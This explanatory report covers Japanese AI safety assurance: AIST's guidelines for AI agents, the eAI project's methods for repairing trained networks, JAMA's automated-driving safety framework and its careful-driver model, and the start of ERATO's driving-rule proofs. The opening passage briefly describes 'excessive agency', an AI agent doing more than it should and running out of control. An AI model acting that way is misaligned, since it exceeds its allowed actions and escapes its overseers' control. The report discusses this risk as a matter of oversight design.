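An agent alternates between planning and acting, so nobody can review the complete plan before it starts. The model also decides during operation which service to call and what data to send. AIST concludes that developers can't guarantee at the design stage that these choices are safe, and that the component that makes the calls has to check them as they happen. Its 2025 guideline requires developers to confirm that an agent doesn't stall or get stuck in a loop. They should also set time limits on calls and control access to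 each tool. AIST warns of "excessive agency", in which an agent does more than it should and in extreme cases runs out of control. AIST wants people to be able to interrupt the system, for example with an emergency stop button.

These requirements apply to individual parts. AIST said in 2025 that it still had to work out how to manage the quality of an agent as a whole, especially the coordination of planning and action, and called this an important task for later revisions. The multimodal guideline excludes agents and assumes that a system makes a single pass from input to output without changing the outside world. Such systems are much easier to test and their records are easier to follow, but the restriction leaves out the products for which AIST had said new methods were needed.

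大岩 argued in July 2025 that it is too late to start building methods and institutions once harm has appeared, and that researchers should anticipate where the technology is going. In a May 2026 talk, he listed agents among AI's expanding roles and called the speed of technical progress the current risk. AIST's committee has met almost weekly since 2018, but its work on agents is already late by his standard.

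## Repairing trained neural networks in the Engineerable AI project

The Engineerable AI (eAI) project developed ways to fix chosen errors in a trained network without retraining it from scratch. A company can correct a network it trains itself, unlike a language model it only buys access to. If tests show that a car's camera system mistakes pedestrians for motorcyclists, the engineers usually collect more pictures of pedestrians and retrain the network. The new version may then fail on pictures that the old one got right, so AIST requires developers to repeat their old tests before an update.

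Fuyuki Ishikawa of NII, who co-wrote QA4AI's 2020 paper, led the project. JST funded it through its Mirai program from January 1, 2021 to March 31, 2025. JST's final report on the project lists eight groups. Those at NII, Kyushu University and the University of Tokyo worked on repair, mainly for automated driving. The Institute of Science Tokyo and Hokkaido University designed networks that learn from less data, and the National Cancer Center and Keio University supplied medical images. Waseda University worked on a framework that connects the analysis of requirements and risks to building and repairing the network. Fujitsu developed one of the repair methods with NII.

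Ishikawa (2023), in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, argues that average performance, such as "at least 85% correct", is not enough for safety. He contrasts the project with explainable AI, which adds reasons to a network's answers, because he wanted to give engineers a way to act on wrong answers.

### Why retraining is hard to control

According to NII's *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception* (2023), engineers often need many attempts to fix one type of error, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once.

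Even ordinary training changes many individual answers. In *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier for ten passes through its data and compared the last two versions on 10,000 test images. On average, 488 answers went from right to wrong and 477 went from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly changed. In a safety-critical product, engineers may have to examine each of the 488 new failures and explain why it is acceptable.

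### How search-based repair works

The basic method comes from the Korean university KAIST, where Sohn, Kang and Yoo presented a tool called Arachne in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Arachne directly changes a small number of the network's weights, the multipliers set during training. In a neuron with the score 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.5, the weights are 2 and −3.

The engineers first collect failures, such as pictures of red lights that a network classifies as yellow. They add a sample of pictures that it classifies correctly and set aside other pictures for a final test.

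Arachne then searches only the last layer for the weights with the most influence on the failures, using two numbers for each weight. One is the weight multiplied by the signal that reaches it, which shows how much it contributes to the answer. If *x*₂ is 0.3, the weight of −3 contributes −0.9. The other is the gradient, which shows how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly. Arachne shortlists the weights with the largest gradients and keeps those that no other weight beats on both numbers.

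Next comes the search for new values, called particle swarm optimization. Each "particle" is one complete list of candidate values for the selected weights, and a swarm might have 200 of them. In every round, each particle moves by a step *v*, which the tool updates as follows:

new *v* = *χ*[*v* + *r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *r*₂(*g* − *x*)]

Here *x* is the particle's current position, *p* is the best position it has found so far, and *g* is the best position any particle has found. The random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ vary the pull toward *p* and *g*, and the constant *χ* keeps the steps from growing too large.

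To decide which position is best, the tool puts each candidate's values into the network, runs it on the collected pictures and calculates a score. Leaving out some terms, the score in Fujitsu's later version is

score = (failures fixed / all failures) + *α* × (correct answers kept / correct answers sampled).

The engineers choose *α*, and a higher value puts more weight on keeping correct answers. The table uses invented numbers for a recognizer with 40 failures and a sample of 500 correct answers.

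| Candidate | Failures fixed | Correct answers broken | Score if *α* = 1 | Score if *α* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 | 50 of 500 | 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65 | 0.75 + 5.40 = 6.15 |
| B | 12 of 40 | 5 of 500 | 0.30 + 0.99 = 1.29 | 0.30 + 5.94 = 6.24 |

With *α* at 1, candidate A wins even though it breaks more answers than it fixes. The formula compares shares, so each fixed failure counts for 1/40 and each broken answer for only 1/500. To give them equal weight, the engineers would have to set *α* to 500/40 = 12.5. Even that may be too low, since each sampled answer represents many others that the network also gets right. The full formulas also give credit for reducing the network's numerical error, so a candidate benefits from almost fixing a picture.

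### NeuRecover compared with retraining

A weight that contributes to a failure may also support many correct answers, and Arachne doesn't check for this when it selects weights. NeuRecover, the method from Fujitsu and NII, checks for it using the network's training history. It compares a recent version of the network with the final one and looks for weights that changed a lot and strongly affect the images that went from right to wrong. It then excludes weights that strongly affect the images that went from wrong to right. NeuRecover also has a new scoring formula, which made more difference than the training history in most of the tests. In one case, NeuRecover broke 4.1% of the correct answers. This rose to 18.7% with Arachne's formula, but only to 6.1% without the exclusion step.

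Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on three image datasets (traffic signs, small color photographs and clothing) with three network designs. They trained each network on four fifths of the training data, used the remaining fifth for repair, and measured the results on separate test images.

When the goal was to fix any failures at all, retraining gave higher accuracy than NeuRecover in all nine combinations of images and network after ten passes of training. For example, one network classified 8,088 of 10,000 photographs correctly. NeuRecover fixed about 320 of its failures and broke about 330 correct answers, while retraining with the extra data fixed about 690 and broke about 410. Tokui and colleagues suggest that retraining does well here because it can fix whichever failures are easiest.

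They then chose one type of error from the photographs, cats classified as dogs, and one from the clothing images, shirts classified as T-shirts. They left out the traffic signs, which had too few examples of any one error. The table gives the results for the same network design, VGG16.

| Target | Method | Target failures fixed | All correct answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
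| Cats | NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| Cats | Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 |
| Cats | Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| Shirts | NeuRecover | 2.0% | 0.3% | +0.1 |
| Shirts | Arachne | 9.5% | 0.7% | −0.2 |
| Shirts | Retraining | 15.3% | 2.8% | −0.3 |

NeuRecover fixed about 16 of the 339 target failures, in which the network mistook cats for dogs, and broke about 40 correct answers across all classes. Retraining fixed about 59 and broke about 400. An engineer who has to investigate every new failure might prefer NeuRecover, but neither result would be good enough if mistaking cats for dogs were a real hazard, because most of the original errors would remain.

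The argument for such cautious repairs is based on companies' needs. At an informal workshop, practitioners from more than ten companies told Tokui and colleagues that they cared about particular errors, such as misreading a stop sign or mistaking another sign for "go ahead". Tokui and colleagues accept that repair involves trade-offs and that no method will improve a network without causing new failures.

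### Weighting errors by their danger

The project's work on driving started from the hazards that network errors could cause. A 2024 poster by Ishikawa, Arcaini and Yoshioka has a table that lists each type of error with a scene, a hazard, a risk level and a decision on whether it is acceptable. In one row, the network misclassifies a pedestrian in front of the car as a motorcyclist. A working group that included practitioners from automakers sorted 12 types of error into three risk levels, and NII combined them into a single risk score.

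*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, presents DistrRep, a method that first repairs these errors separately by type. For each type, it selects weights and searches for new values, producing a repaired network specialized in that error. A final search then merges the changes from these networks into one, using the risk score to prioritize the changes.

The researchers cropped images of individual objects from an existing set of driving scenes and tested three networks. *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep* (Ishikawa and Arcaini, 2023) gives the average changes for one of them, EfficientNetB7. A positive change in the risk score is an improvement.

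| Method | Change in risk score | Change in plain accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DistrRep | +7.57 | −5.80 |
| Arachne | −1.09 | −11.77 |
| Arachne, aimed at the risk score | +1.44 | −18.30 |
| Four kinds of retraining | −0.18 to +0.87 | −0.35 to +0.22 |

Two of the four retraining methods gave extra weight to the dangerous errors, but they did no better than the other two. This is good evidence that weighting these errors more heavily may not be enough, at least for this network.

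However, DistrRep also caused a large drop in accuracy of 5.8 points, or 580 more wrong labels for every 10,000 objects. That could be acceptable if the new errors are harmless, such as confusing a bus with a truck, but it depends entirely on the risk levels. The search accounts only for what the working group included in the score. If the group left out a dangerous error, DistrRep could make it more common and still improve the score.

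### A trial at Fujitsu

The test closest to industrial use was on a network that sorted 10,186 of Fujitsu's own pictures of cars into seven classes. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial, which the team first presented in 2023. Nobody had recorded the network's training history, so the team used NeuRecoverLite, a simpler version of NeuRecover that selects weights that affect failures but not correct answers.

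Fujitsu's customers often expect an update to break nothing, as with conventional software. The team therefore tried to repair errors on partly hidden cars and on front or rear views without causing new failures in the class being repaired. In a third experiment, front and rear views were rare during training and became common later. The team tried 66 settings by hand and ran each ten times.

The researchers avoided a fall in overall accuracy in all three experiments. For front and rear views, they also found settings that broke no correct answers in the target class, but found none for partly hidden cars. Raising *α* reduced both broken answers and repairs. When they allowed no new failures in either the training or the test data, very few repairs remained, sometimes one or none. Some of these "repaired" networks were almost identical to the originals.

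The team also seems to have chosen which settings to report based on their results on the test images. With 66 settings to choose from, a setting may do well partly by luck, so a company would need new images to confirm that the repair was safe.

### How much assurance a repair gives

All these repairs depend on statistical testing. Suppose a repaired recognizer keeps all 500 correct answers on pictures the search did not use. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a claim that the repair broke at most 0.6% of the network's correct answers. The 500 answers used to score candidate repairs are much weaker evidence, because the search chose the new weights partly to keep them.

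*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that finds the smallest change to one layer that provably makes the network give the right answer on chosen inputs. It can also guarantee the right answers for infinitely many inputs if engineers can describe them as a region with flat sides. As with certified robustness, the guarantee doesn't extend beyond that region.

Nakagawa and colleagues accept that nobody can repair a network on data they don't have, and that preventing new failures on unknown data is inherently difficult. They argue that a repair that works on known data is still useful, because customers may at least want assurance that known problems are gone. Sohn and colleagues had made a similarly modest claim for Arachne, describing it as a temporary patch until developers can retrain the network properly.

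This seems right for an urgent fix, but a later comparison casts doubt on repair as a general method. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods, including Arachne, NeuRecover and DistrRep, under the same conditions. Jianjun Zhao, who led the eAI project's group at Kyushu University, was a co-author. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected more errors than those that adjust selected neurons, and all the methods worked less well on larger networks. No method achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

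The comparison by You and colleagues doesn't settle whether DistrRep is better at reducing a short list of dangerous errors, because it measured general correctness, on which retraining had already done better in NeuRecover's own tests. It does help explain why companies hesitate to use repair methods. Their paper cites an interview study that found industry had not adopted such methods. Practitioners distrusted the published evaluations, some of which had used test data for the repair itself, and worried about side effects.

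### Results at the end of the project

In its final driving trial, the project tracked 16 measures of different classification errors and improved more than half of them while staying within the required limits on performance. The final report doesn't give the size of the improvements. The medical trial used the project's methods for building networks from little data. For two major cancers, the new systems cut by at least half the number of rare, atypical lesions that conventional AI missed.

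JST's evaluators gave the project an A and noted that its members had founded or planned start-ups in both fields. They also said that the medical systems still needed regulatory approval and that companies still needed practical tools and trials in real use. The project has put its repair toolkit on GitHub.

Some of the work has continued in industry. In 2025, Aisin, a Japanese car parts maker, announced a paper with Ishikawa and Arcaini that extends search-based repair to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels the parts of an image rather than the whole image. Ishikawa has described eAI as the complement to NII's ERATO project, which studies whether a car drives safely, while eAI deals with the less certain question of what its camera images show.

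## The automakers' safety framework for automated driving

The eAI project tried to correct what a car's cameras recognize. Carmakers also have to decide whether the whole car drives safely enough to sell, and JAMA's framework gives them a common method for making that decision. It applies to vehicles at automation Level 3 or higher, in which the system does all the driving under stated conditions.

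The basic principle comes from WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle regulations, which said in 2019 that automated vehicles must not cause injury or death in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". JAMA tries to make both conditions measurable. It counts a situation as foreseeable if traffic data show that it happens often enough to be expected, and a crash as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. An automated car has to avoid every crash that meets both conditions.

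If a situation is foreseeable but a careful driver couldn't avoid the crash, the car should reduce the harm as far as it can. If a driver could have prevented a crash in a situation that nobody foresaw, companies should record the case and use it to improve later systems. JAMA leaves crashes that are neither foreseeable nor preventable to insurance and other social measures.

### Who does what

JAMA writes the framework. A Toyota engineer chairs its committee, with deputies from Honda and Nissan, and all six advisers come from JARI, the institute at the center of METI's SAKURA project. SAKURA measures traffic, builds the scenario database and models the careful driver. A third group, the Driving Intelligence Validation Platform (DIVP), simulates what a car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) would receive in a given scene.

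*ADS Safety Assurance Initiative in Japan* (Inoue, 2024) describes how the groups divide the work. Inoue, a professor at the Kanagawa Institute of Technology, leads the joint project. METI has had SAKURA, DIVP and AD-URBAN work together since fiscal 2023. AD-URBAN develops recognition software and tests it on city streets. SAKURA supplies the traffic situations, DIVP the virtual sensors and AD-URBAN the software that interprets the sensor data.

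JAMA first wrote the framework for limited-access highways, which have no intersections or pedestrians, and then extended it. The table's dates come from JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver. 4.0* (2025) and the framework's revision history.

| Version | Published | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | October 2020 | The basic method, for limited-access highways |
| 2.0 | December 2021 | Physical models of sensor failures, advice on checking simulators, and a simulation method for UN Regulation 157 |
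| 3.0 | December 2022 | Traffic scenarios for ordinary roads, and a check against Japanese crash data |
| 4.0 | December 2025 | Scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, blind spots on ordinary roads, and a list of definitions |

### Sorting the hazards

JAMA rejects two other ways of deciding what to test. The first, driving billions of miles, would take too long and could still miss hazards that appear after the car goes on sale. The second, used by Germany's PEGASUS project, sorts recorded traffic and crashes into scenarios. JAMA objects that such a catalog depends on how much traffic has been recorded, and that the recordings rarely show why a sensor failed.

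The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases its framework on the driving task. A car has to perceive its surroundings, decide what to do and control its own movement, and each of these can go wrong for physical reasons. Perception disturbances keep the sensors from detecting things correctly, as when low sun blinds a camera. Traffic disturbances are dangerous movements by other road users, such as a car cutting in. Vehicle-control disturbances push the car off its path even though it perceived and decided correctly, for example when a gust of wind hits it on a wet curve.

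JAMA defines its traffic scenarios with a grid that combines four kinds of road (plain road, merge, branch and intersection) with what the automated car is doing and what another vehicle does to get in its way. On a plain road, the automated car can keep its lane or change lanes, and JAMA counts eight possible conflicts for each, or 16 scenarios. Merges and branches have 12 each and intersections have 18, for a total of 58. In scenario 4, the automated car keeps its lane on a plain road and another car moves in front of it. A smaller grid for pedestrians has eight scenarios, based on whether the person is already in the car's path or enters it.

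Each scenario then becomes more specific in two steps. "Another car cuts in" is a functional scenario. Adding ranges for the speeds and distances makes it a logical scenario, and choosing one value from each range makes it a concrete scenario that testers can run on a track or in a simulator. Researchers have since written such scenarios in a formal logic so that a computer can check them.

JAMA's table of sensor problems lists possible causes along one side and their physical effects along the other. Different causes often have the same effect. For example, a manhole cover and a metal joint in the road both produce strong radar reflections that can hide a real object. JAMA lets testers use one cause to represent others with the same effect, provided the test is at least as severe as the conditions the car is meant to handle.

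JAMA considers a car controllable while it uses at most 75% of the available tire grip. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, this limit is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56 G, where 1 G is the acceleration of gravity. The sharpest standard curve on a Japanese highway uses 0.11 G at 100 km/h, which leaves 0.45 G for wind, bumps and sudden maneuvers. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.3, only about 0.12 G is left. An automated car has to stay stable within these limits, and beyond them it should brake to reduce harm.

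### How measured traffic sets the foreseeable range

To find out which cut-ins are foreseeable, researchers record traffic with measuring vehicles and fixed cameras and pick out the cut-ins. They count a case only if the other car is slower, is less than 100 meters ahead, and moves over from the next lane with nothing in between. For each cut-in, they note the two speeds, the gap, and the other car's highest sideways speed.

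The difference in speed depends on how fast the rear car is going and is also related to the gap. Sideways speed is only weakly related to the other values, so JAMA treats it as independent and multiplies the probabilities. If one cut-in in 1,000 has a certain short gap and high closing speed, and one in 100 has a certain high sideways speed, the estimate for both together is one in 100,000.

This shortcut could be wrong in the cases that matter most. A driver about to miss an exit may cut in both unusually close and fast. If so, the multiplication underestimates how common the combination is, even though the two values are nearly unrelated in ordinary traffic.

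Someone also has to set the threshold for how rare a situation can be and still count as foreseeable. JAMA says that this threshold should reflect considerations such as social acceptability, so traffic data alone can't determine it. Fleet size also matters. One driver may never encounter a one-in-100,000 cut-in, but a fleet that encounters 10 million cut-ins a year would encounter about 100 of them.

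### What a careful driver could prevent

The other boundary comes from a simple mathematical model of a driver. JAMA's driver is always alert, obeys the law and avoids collisions by braking. JAMA leaves out swerving because it could endanger others. These are the model's values for a cut-in:

| What the model specifies | Value | Where JAMA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement that the driver ignores as normal wandering | Up to 0.375 m either side of the lane's center | Median of observed traffic |
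| Time to judge the cut-in dangerous | 0.4 s | Driving simulator test with 20 ordinary drivers |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | Figure used by Japanese police and courts |
| Time to collision below which the driver brakes hard | 2.0 s | UN guidelines on collision warnings |
| Time from the start of braking to full braking | 0.6 s | Emergency braking by drivers with safety training |
| Full braking | 0.774 G, or about 7.6 m/s² | Tests with 183 drivers with safety training |

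Suppose an automated car is traveling at 90 km/h, and a car in the next lane at 54 km/h starts to cut in. The automated car is closing in at 36 km/h, or 10 m/s. The other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s, a little below the maximum of 1.8 m/s that JAMA takes from observed traffic. To find out whether a crash could be prevented, the tester puts the model driver in the automated car's place. The table shows the remaining gap for two starting distances.

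| Time | What happens | Gap if it starts at 25 m | Gap if it starts at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts to move sideways | 25.0 m | 20.0 m |
| 0.25 s | It passes 0.375 m, and the driver notices | 22.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 0.65 s | The driver judges it dangerous | 18.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 1.40 s | Braking starts | 11.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 2.00 s | Braking reaches full force | 5.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2.06 s | | 5.0 m | Crash at a closing speed of about 26 km/h |
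| 3.02 s | The two cars' speeds match | 1.5 m | |

The driver needs about 23.5 meters: 14 before braking starts, 5.5 while the braking force builds up, and 4 at full force. At 25 meters the crash is preventable, so an automated car that hits the other car fails, but at 20 meters the crash counts as unpreventable. The calculation leaves out automatic emergency braking, which JAMA adds to the driver's braking, and applies only to roads with good grip.

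The 2-second threshold matters when the gap is larger. If the other car cuts in 50 meters ahead, the model driver recognizes the cut-in but doesn't brake until the gap has shrunk to 20 meters. Braking then still avoids a crash, though most careful drivers would ease off the accelerator well before that.

JAMA's choices make this driver better than average in some ways. In the simulator, drivers took about 0.8 seconds to judge a cut-in dangerous the first time and 0.4 seconds the second time, when they knew what might happen. JAMA uses 0.4 seconds. Ordinary drivers also braked less hard than the trained ones, at 0.689 G. With 0.8 seconds and 0.689 G in the calculation above, the driver would need about 28 meters instead of 23.5.

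The model covers only dangers that others create. When the automated car itself changes lanes or turns across traffic, JAMA applies a rule from Japan's Road Traffic Act that the maneuver must not force another driver to brake or swerve suddenly. The car must therefore leave enough margin that the other driver doesn't feel obstructed, and the margin needed varies by maneuver.

### The method in ISO 34502 and UN Regulation 157

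ISO 34502, published in 2022, contains the same basic method. It sorts critical scenarios by whether they concern perception, traffic or vehicle control, and sets safety goals using the "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" test. Its scope statement, published by BSI, restricts it to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and how the car communicates with its user. JAMA's material on intersections, pedestrians and cyclists therefore goes beyond the standard.

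UN Regulation 157 is narrower but has legal force. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a highway and let the person at the wheel do something else. According to NEDO, the UN has raised the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. The regulation covers three kinds of danger: a car cutting in, a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal a slower or stopped one, and a car ahead braking hard. Its annex includes two driver models, one of them JAMA's, that regulators may use as guidance on which crashes are preventable.

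JAMA's framework describes how a maker can test for this in simulation. For each pair of speeds, the maker finds the shortest gap at which a crash is preventable, then runs the system at that gap and at gaps 1 and 2 meters longer. It varies the sideways speed in steps of 0.1 m/s up to 3 m/s, which makes up to 90 runs per pair. The maker also does fewer runs at gaps 10 and 30 meters longer to check easier cases. The car must not crash in any run.

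The automaker also runs some cut-ins with a gap 5 meters shorter than the boundary. The car may crash in these, but it must keep acting to avoid the collision. Otherwise, a system could pass by handling the preventable cases and not responding in the rest.

Simulated results are useful only if the real car does at least as well. JAMA therefore has the maker repeat some scenarios on a test track and compare the distances remaining at the end. If the real car consistently keeps more distance than the simulated one, the simulated result is a cautious estimate. The real and simulated cars could still differ in scenarios that weren't repeated on the track.

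### Whether the grid is complete

Like AIST's coverage standards, the grid covers only the categories its authors listed. JAMA uses crash records to look for missing categories, so what it finds depends heavily on those records.

JAMA found that the grid covered 6,787 of the 7,567 highway crashes in a German database, or about 90%. Another 49 crashes, about 0.65%, involved road features that Japanese road rules don't include. The remaining 731, almost 10%, mostly involved illegal behavior, such as driving the wrong way, or things like animals and objects on the road. In a similar comparison, the grid covered only 6 of the 16 American crash categories that occur on highways.

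JAMA replies that most of the crashes the framework doesn't cover are hard for an automated car to prevent and call for measures such as stricter enforcement. This is only partly convincing, because a crash can be foreseeable even if it is unusual or involves illegal driving. Better policing could reduce wrong-way driving, but an automated car will still meet some wrong-way drivers, and a careful human who saw one coming would slow down and move over.

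JAMA took 633,639 crash records from 2018 and 2019, selected those between vehicles, and considered each crash from the position of every vehicle that an automated car could replace. This gave about a million crash situations, and the grid covered 99.89% of them. The records for the other 0.11% lacked enough detail to classify them. The categories are so broad that almost any collision between two moving vehicles fits one of them. The figure is good evidence that the grid leaves out no type of two-vehicle crash in Japan, but it does not show that a car that passes the tests would have avoided those crashes.

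Broad categories can also hide differences among the cases they cover. JAMA first took the sharpest highway curve from Japan's road regulations, which allow a radius of 380 meters at a design speed of 100 km/h in special cases. Map data then showed many places on Tokyo's highways with a radius below 100 meters. The framework already included curves, but tests based on the regulations would have missed the sharpest ones.

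Most of the 58 scenarios also involve only two vehicles. JAMA treats more complicated traffic as a chain of events in which a car ahead brakes, the automated car moves to avoid it, and a third car enters the same space. The number of cases grows quickly. When a car ahead brakes, JAMA considers five spaces around the automated car that another vehicle might occupy, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, not counting differences in speed. JAMA describes how to generate such cases, but it doesn't have a crash-data check for them like the one for two-vehicle scenarios.

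### Whether a careful driver is good enough

The driver model is used to decide which crashes are excused. If the modeled driver reacts too slowly, an automated car can pass the safety assessment even though it hits vehicles that human drivers would have avoided.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested this with 38 near-crashes recorded on American roads. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked in time. They reconstructed the movements from video, removed the driver's braking and let the model drive instead. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash, and JAMA's model crashed in three of those.

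The model braked in 34 of the 38 cases, and in 27 of them it braked later than the human had. The median delay was half a second. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. People seem to react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model always responds a fixed time after the car leaves its wandering zone.

The sample is small, and three crashes in 24 are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The researchers also chose events in which the human had succeeded, so the lack of human crashes isn't surprising. But only 3 of the 685 events they chose from were crashes, and two thirds of the drivers were under 35, so these probably weren't exceptionally careful people. A model of a competent and careful driver should have done at least as well as these drivers.

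The regulation's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. It had no crashes and usually braked earlier than the humans, by a median of 0.7 seconds. But it sometimes reacted to small movements within a lane, and once to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues think it may therefore classify some crashes as preventable when no human could prevent them. Such an error would be unfair to a carmaker, but less dangerous than excusing crashes that ordinary people avoid.

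Part of the problem may be where the numbers come from. JAMA's 0.4 seconds comes from a simulator, and it applies to every cut-in. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that reaction times from controlled experiments fit real traffic poorly, because people's timing depends on the situation. In many real conflicts, it isn't clear when the danger begins. The researchers work at the robotaxi company Waymo, which has an interest in how regulators judge automated cars, but the American near-crashes support their point.

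JAMA defends its standard partly on legal grounds, because criminal negligence cases commonly use an ordinary driver's ability as the reference. JAMA also argues that real drivers are often distracted or hesitate, so a car that always performs like an alert driver in an experiment should reduce accidents. That seems right for crashes caused by inattention, but it doesn't address the objection about fast cut-ins, in which the human drivers were paying attention and the model was still too slow. Version 4.0, which came out after the study, keeps the same constants.

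Even a realistic human driver may be too low a standard for a machine. In the example above, the crash at 20 meters counts as unpreventable, but a car that started braking 0.35 seconds sooner would have avoided it, and a computer doesn't need time to move a foot between pedals. JAMA asks for performance at least equal to the careful driver's and expects the car to keep trying in unpreventable cases, but makers get no credit under any pass mark for avoiding more of those crashes.

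The framework also leaves out much of what makes human drivers careful. If a truck ahead has a badly tied load, a careful driver keeps back before anything falls. JAMA excludes this kind of anticipation from its common tests because a collision isn't yet certain and because it considers anticipation part of the competition between makers. This keeps the tests simple, but a car that follows the truck closely and brakes well when the load falls could do as well as one that never got into danger.

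### Sensors and learned driving

The cut-in calculation assumes that the automated car sees the other vehicle. JAMA also requires the car to avoid the same crashes when rain, glare or dirt interferes with its sensors. Testers can't produce bad weather on demand, so DIVP recreates these conditions in simulation. DIVP's *令和7年度「無人自動運転等のCASE対応に向けた実証・支援事業（仮想空間での自動運転安全性評価環境の構築）」_2025年度成果報告* (2026) describes one platform for generating a scenario, measuring recognition and checking how the vehicle responds.

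In one of DIVP's tests, software had to recognize traffic lights in the rain. Inoue reports these recognition rates:

| | Normal weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Public roads | 98.2% | 98.4% (a few millimeters an hour) |
| DIVP simulation | 98.9% | 86.8% (intense rain) |

Light rain made no noticeable difference on real roads. In the simulated downpour, raindrops hid some lights and changed the apparent color of others, and more than one light in eight went unrecognized. Road tests in ordinary rain would probably miss this weakness. The road tests included no rain that heavy, so they can't confirm the simulated recognition rate of 86.8%. The simulation closely matched the road tests in normal weather, which makes it more credible but doesn't show that its heavy rain is realistic.

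Simulating every sensor in detail takes a lot of computing, so the three METI projects split the work into two stages. They first run the detailed simulation to learn when the recognition software stops detecting an object, for example at what distance or when a building hides part of it. They then put these limits into a faster traffic simulation and check whether the car still avoids a collision. In one case, an automated vehicle got stuck at an intersection because it couldn't distinguish a crossing car from a building's shadow.

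This approach works well if recognition fails for physical reasons that a tester can vary, such as distance or contrast. Neural networks also fail for other reasons, such as an object's absence from the training data. JAMA's table of camera problems has a column for such objects, but testers can't use physics to determine which objects those are or how unusual they have to be before the network misses them. It is also risky to let one cause represent another, as JAMA does for radar reflections, because a network can give different answers for nearly identical pictures.

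JAMA's main protection is to judge the whole car rather than each sensor. If the camera misses a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume but the radar detects the person, the car can still stop. As with the warehouse cart's laser scanner, this helps only if the sensors don't miss the same things. The software also has to act on the radar's detection when the camera has missed the person.

The split between stages is harder to maintain in end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. In May 2026, a working group at Japan's transport ministry listed the development of such vehicles among the industry's main technical changes. An end-to-end network may not produce a separate list of recognized objects, so there may be no first-stage output to measure and pass to the second stage. JAMA's grouping of hazards by perception, decision and control also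 fits the internal structure of such a system less well.

Testers could still run the cut-ins, since they only need to see whether the car crashes, but the results would cover less. With a conventional braking program, engineers can usually explain why a car that stops in time from 24 meters will also stop from 30, so a few tests near the boundary support a claim about all longer distances. They can't assume this of a neural network, which might handle a white van at 24 meters and miss a silver one at 30.

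The UN's drafts have also moved away from relying on fixed tests. NEDO describes a 2025 draft regulation for automated vehicles that isn't limited to highways. Under the draft, makers would have to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is free of unreasonable risk where it is supposed to operate. NEDO thinks regulators made the change because they realized conventional tests couldn't cover vehicles with no set limits on where they drive. A maker could use JAMA's scenarios as part of its safety case, but it would still have to explain why its car should behave well in situations that fall between the ones it tested.

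## The ERATO project's proofs of safe driving rules

A mathematical proof could cover the speeds and distances that fall between JAMA's tests. The ERATO Metamathematics for Systems Design project, which JST funded from October 2016 to March 2025, tried to produce such proofs for driving rules. Ichiro Hasuo of NII led the project.

The project aimed to extend formal methods from software to physical machines, especially cars. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does. The project's website, ERATO MMSD, lists continuous motion, probability and time among the things the extended methods must handle.

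Researchers can prove things about a program because its code describes it exactly. To do the same for a car, someone would first have to write equations for its engine, tires and control software, including any neural networks. Hasuo (2024), in *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術*, says that an ordinary simulation model takes months to build and usually doesn't help with proofs. In much of the project's industrial work, engineers therefore skipped the model and wrote only the requirement in a formal language, which software used to automate routine analysis. The partners included Mitsubishi Electric, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Toyota. In one case, the software tuned a power-plant gas turbine in three hours, a job that had taken experts seven person-days, and found a better answer.

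JST calls automated driving the project's strategic application. NII's *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, a 2022 news release, argues that people will accept such cars only if somebody can explain why they are safe, and that anyone can follow a proof step by step. Proofs were also feasible for driving because a method called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets rules for each car's behavior on the road without requiring a model of what is inside the car.

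### The safe following distance

RSS comes from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that belonged to Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from five common-sense duties. A driver shouldn't hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should be careful where visibility is poor, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. They didn't promise that an automated car would never be in an accident, which they dismissed as utopian because the car shares the road with human drivers. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the duties to contracts, since each car has to keep them and may assume that the others do too.

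An RSS rule defines such a duty precisely for one kind of situation. It consists of a condition that the car can check at any moment and a response to carry out when the condition is about to fail. The proof has to show that the car won't collide if it starts the response while the condition still holds.

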